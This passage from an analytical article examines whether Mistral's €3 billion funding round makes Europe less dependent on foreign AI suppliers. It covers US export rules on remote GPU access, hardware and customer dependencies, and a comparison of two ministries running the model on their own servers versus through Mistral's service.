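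Another part of the rule already requires data centre operators in Europe to have a US licence to provide large amounts of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's performance on this measure is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia GB200 does about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 40,000 units, so about 300 of them reach the threshold.

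Mistral's main cluster was announced with 18,000 chips. Mistral can probably still run Z.ai's GLM model for a French bank, because the bank, not Z.ai, is using the computing. But it would need Washington's permission to rent 400 chips to a European carmaker with a Chinese parent. The US government therefore already has a say in whom Mistral serves from a data centre near Paris.

A ban on new chips would take effect much more slowly than the June order, because installed chips would keep working. It would hurt Mistral's expansion first. The company still needs about 120 megawatts at sites it hasn't named to meet its target for the end of 2027, and filling that capacity would take nearly 60,000 chips of the kind it bought in March.

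### Two ministries

Suppose a ministry in Lisbon has downloaded Large 4 and runs it on eight of its own Nvidia B300 chips, while a ministry in Vienna uses the same model through Mistral's EU address. The table shows what each would keep if somebody withdrew.

| Who withdraws | Lisbon, with its own servers | Vienna, with Mistral's service |
|---|---|---|
| US government bans chip sales and American cloud services | Keeps the model and its data, but can't buy more chips | Keeps what runs on Mistral's own chips, but could lose features that rely on American subprocessors within hours |
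| Nvidia stops deliveries and support | Keeps everything until chips start to fail | Keeps the service, but Mistral can't add capacity when demand grows |
| Mistral ends the service | Keeps the model, but gets no new versions or help from engineers | Loses access at once and has about 30 days to retrieve its data |

The Lisbon ministry is safer in every row, but if one of its eight chips fails and it can't buy another, it will have to switch to the compressed version of Large 4. A spare chip or two would be a cheap way to guard against this. The ministry also has to pay for the hardware, about €410,000 at the price per chip implied by Mistral's March loan, and employ people who can run it.

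The Vienna ministry could get much of the same protection by downloading Large 4 now and practising how to run it. A day's test on eight rented chips would cost roughly €600 to €1,200. If Mistral then withdrew, the ministry could run its own copy on rented chips while it looked for a permanent arrangement. It couldn't simply switch to another company's Large 4 service, because the licence requires hosts to get Mistral's permission.

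A French developer under French and EU law is a much safer supplier for Austria and Portugal than one that has to obey an American export order. But France is still a foreign country to them, and "European" independence here means that the other 26 EU governments rely on a French company.

### The remaining dependencies

The table lists the main foreign dependencies that remain after the round. The last column is a rough judgement of how soon Mistral's customers would notice if each one were withdrawn.

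| Dependency | Who could withdraw | When customers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Subprocessors outside the chosen region | The subprocessor or its government | Within hours, for the features it supports |
| Nvidia chips | Nvidia or the US government | After months or years, as growth stops and chips fail |
| Memory, mostly South Korean | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron or their governments | After months, through fewer new servers |
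| Microsoft's purchase of capacity | Microsoft or the US government | After months, if Mistral loses the income |
| American shareholders | Enough shareholders voting together | After months or years, through a sale or a change of strategy |

Samsung's investment may make Mistral's memory supply more secure, but no public contract guarantees this. Microsoft's contract creates two risks. Mistral may borrow against income that a US order could interrupt, and capacity reserved for Microsoft isn't available to European customers in an emergency. Neither company has published the terms that determine whether Mistral could take back any of that capacity.

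Owning shares in Mistral does not let an American fund switch off its models or read its customers' data, though people often treat the American shareholders as the main threat to the company's independence. A small stake does not normally come with a veto either, and all 23 investors in the September round together bought only about 14% of the company.

Control of Mistral depends on whether any investor has special rights, and that information isn't public. As a French simplified joint-stock company, Mistral can largely write its own voting rules, so adding up shareholdings by nationality can't establish who controls it.

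A buyer from outside the EU generally needs the French economy minister's approval to take control of a French company working on sensitive technologies, which include AI. The minister could therefore block an American takeover of Mistral even if every shareholder wanted to sell. If the minister allowed one, the US government could restrict Mistral's future models much more easily, though copies already downloaded would keep running.

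### Does the round make Europe more independent?

Supporters can argue that the round should be judged against a Europe with no large AI developer of its own. The June order worked within hours because the models ran only on servers that Anthropic or its American partners controlled. Large 4 can't be cut off that way because thousands of organisations have copied its weights. Investors can't take those copies back either, so it hardly matters here that a South Korean company led the round. The €3 billion also makes it more likely that Mistral will release a successor. A usable alternative would make an American threat to cut off access less frightening, even if nobody ever had to switch to it.

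Critics can reply that Europe is only replacing one set of foreign suppliers with another. Mistral's computing plans rely on American chips, and Microsoft is the largest announced customer, even though Olivier Sichel, head of Caisse des Dépôts, called "innovating without relying on foreign actors" an imperative when he endorsed the plans in August. Europe also didn't need Mistral to get models that can't be switched off, because its organisations can already download Chinese ones, several of which score higher than Large 4.

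The supporters rightly point out that Z.ai or DeepSeek could stop releasing the weights of their Chinese models whenever they or the Chinese government chose, and that a European ministry may want a supplier it can take to court. They are also right that the new dependencies are slower to cause harm. If Nvidia's deliveries stopped, Europe could keep using the chips it has already installed for years. It could bargain in the meantime, since the factories that make advanced processors and memory need ASML's machines.

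But extra time only helps if Europe uses it, and the round doesn't fund a European alternative to Nvidia's processors or South Korean memory. Large 4 is also a limited substitute, since even one of Anthropic's smaller models scores higher on the main independent index. It may be good enough for summarising documents, but an organisation that lost its best American coding model would find Large 4 noticeably worse.

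On balance, the round increases Europe's independence, mostly for organisations that run the models themselves. It does much less for the far larger number that would need somebody else's servers. Anthropic's sales were running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If a fifth came from Europe (the real share may be quite different), that would be $13.6 billion a year. At the $20 billion per gigawatt in Mensch's example, Mistral's 44 megawatts near Paris could replace about 6% of that. Spending the entire €3 billion on data centres, without debt, would raise the figure to about 20%. Even reaching 20% would require Mistral to stop training, Microsoft to use none of the capacity, and OpenAI's and Google's European customers to need none of it.
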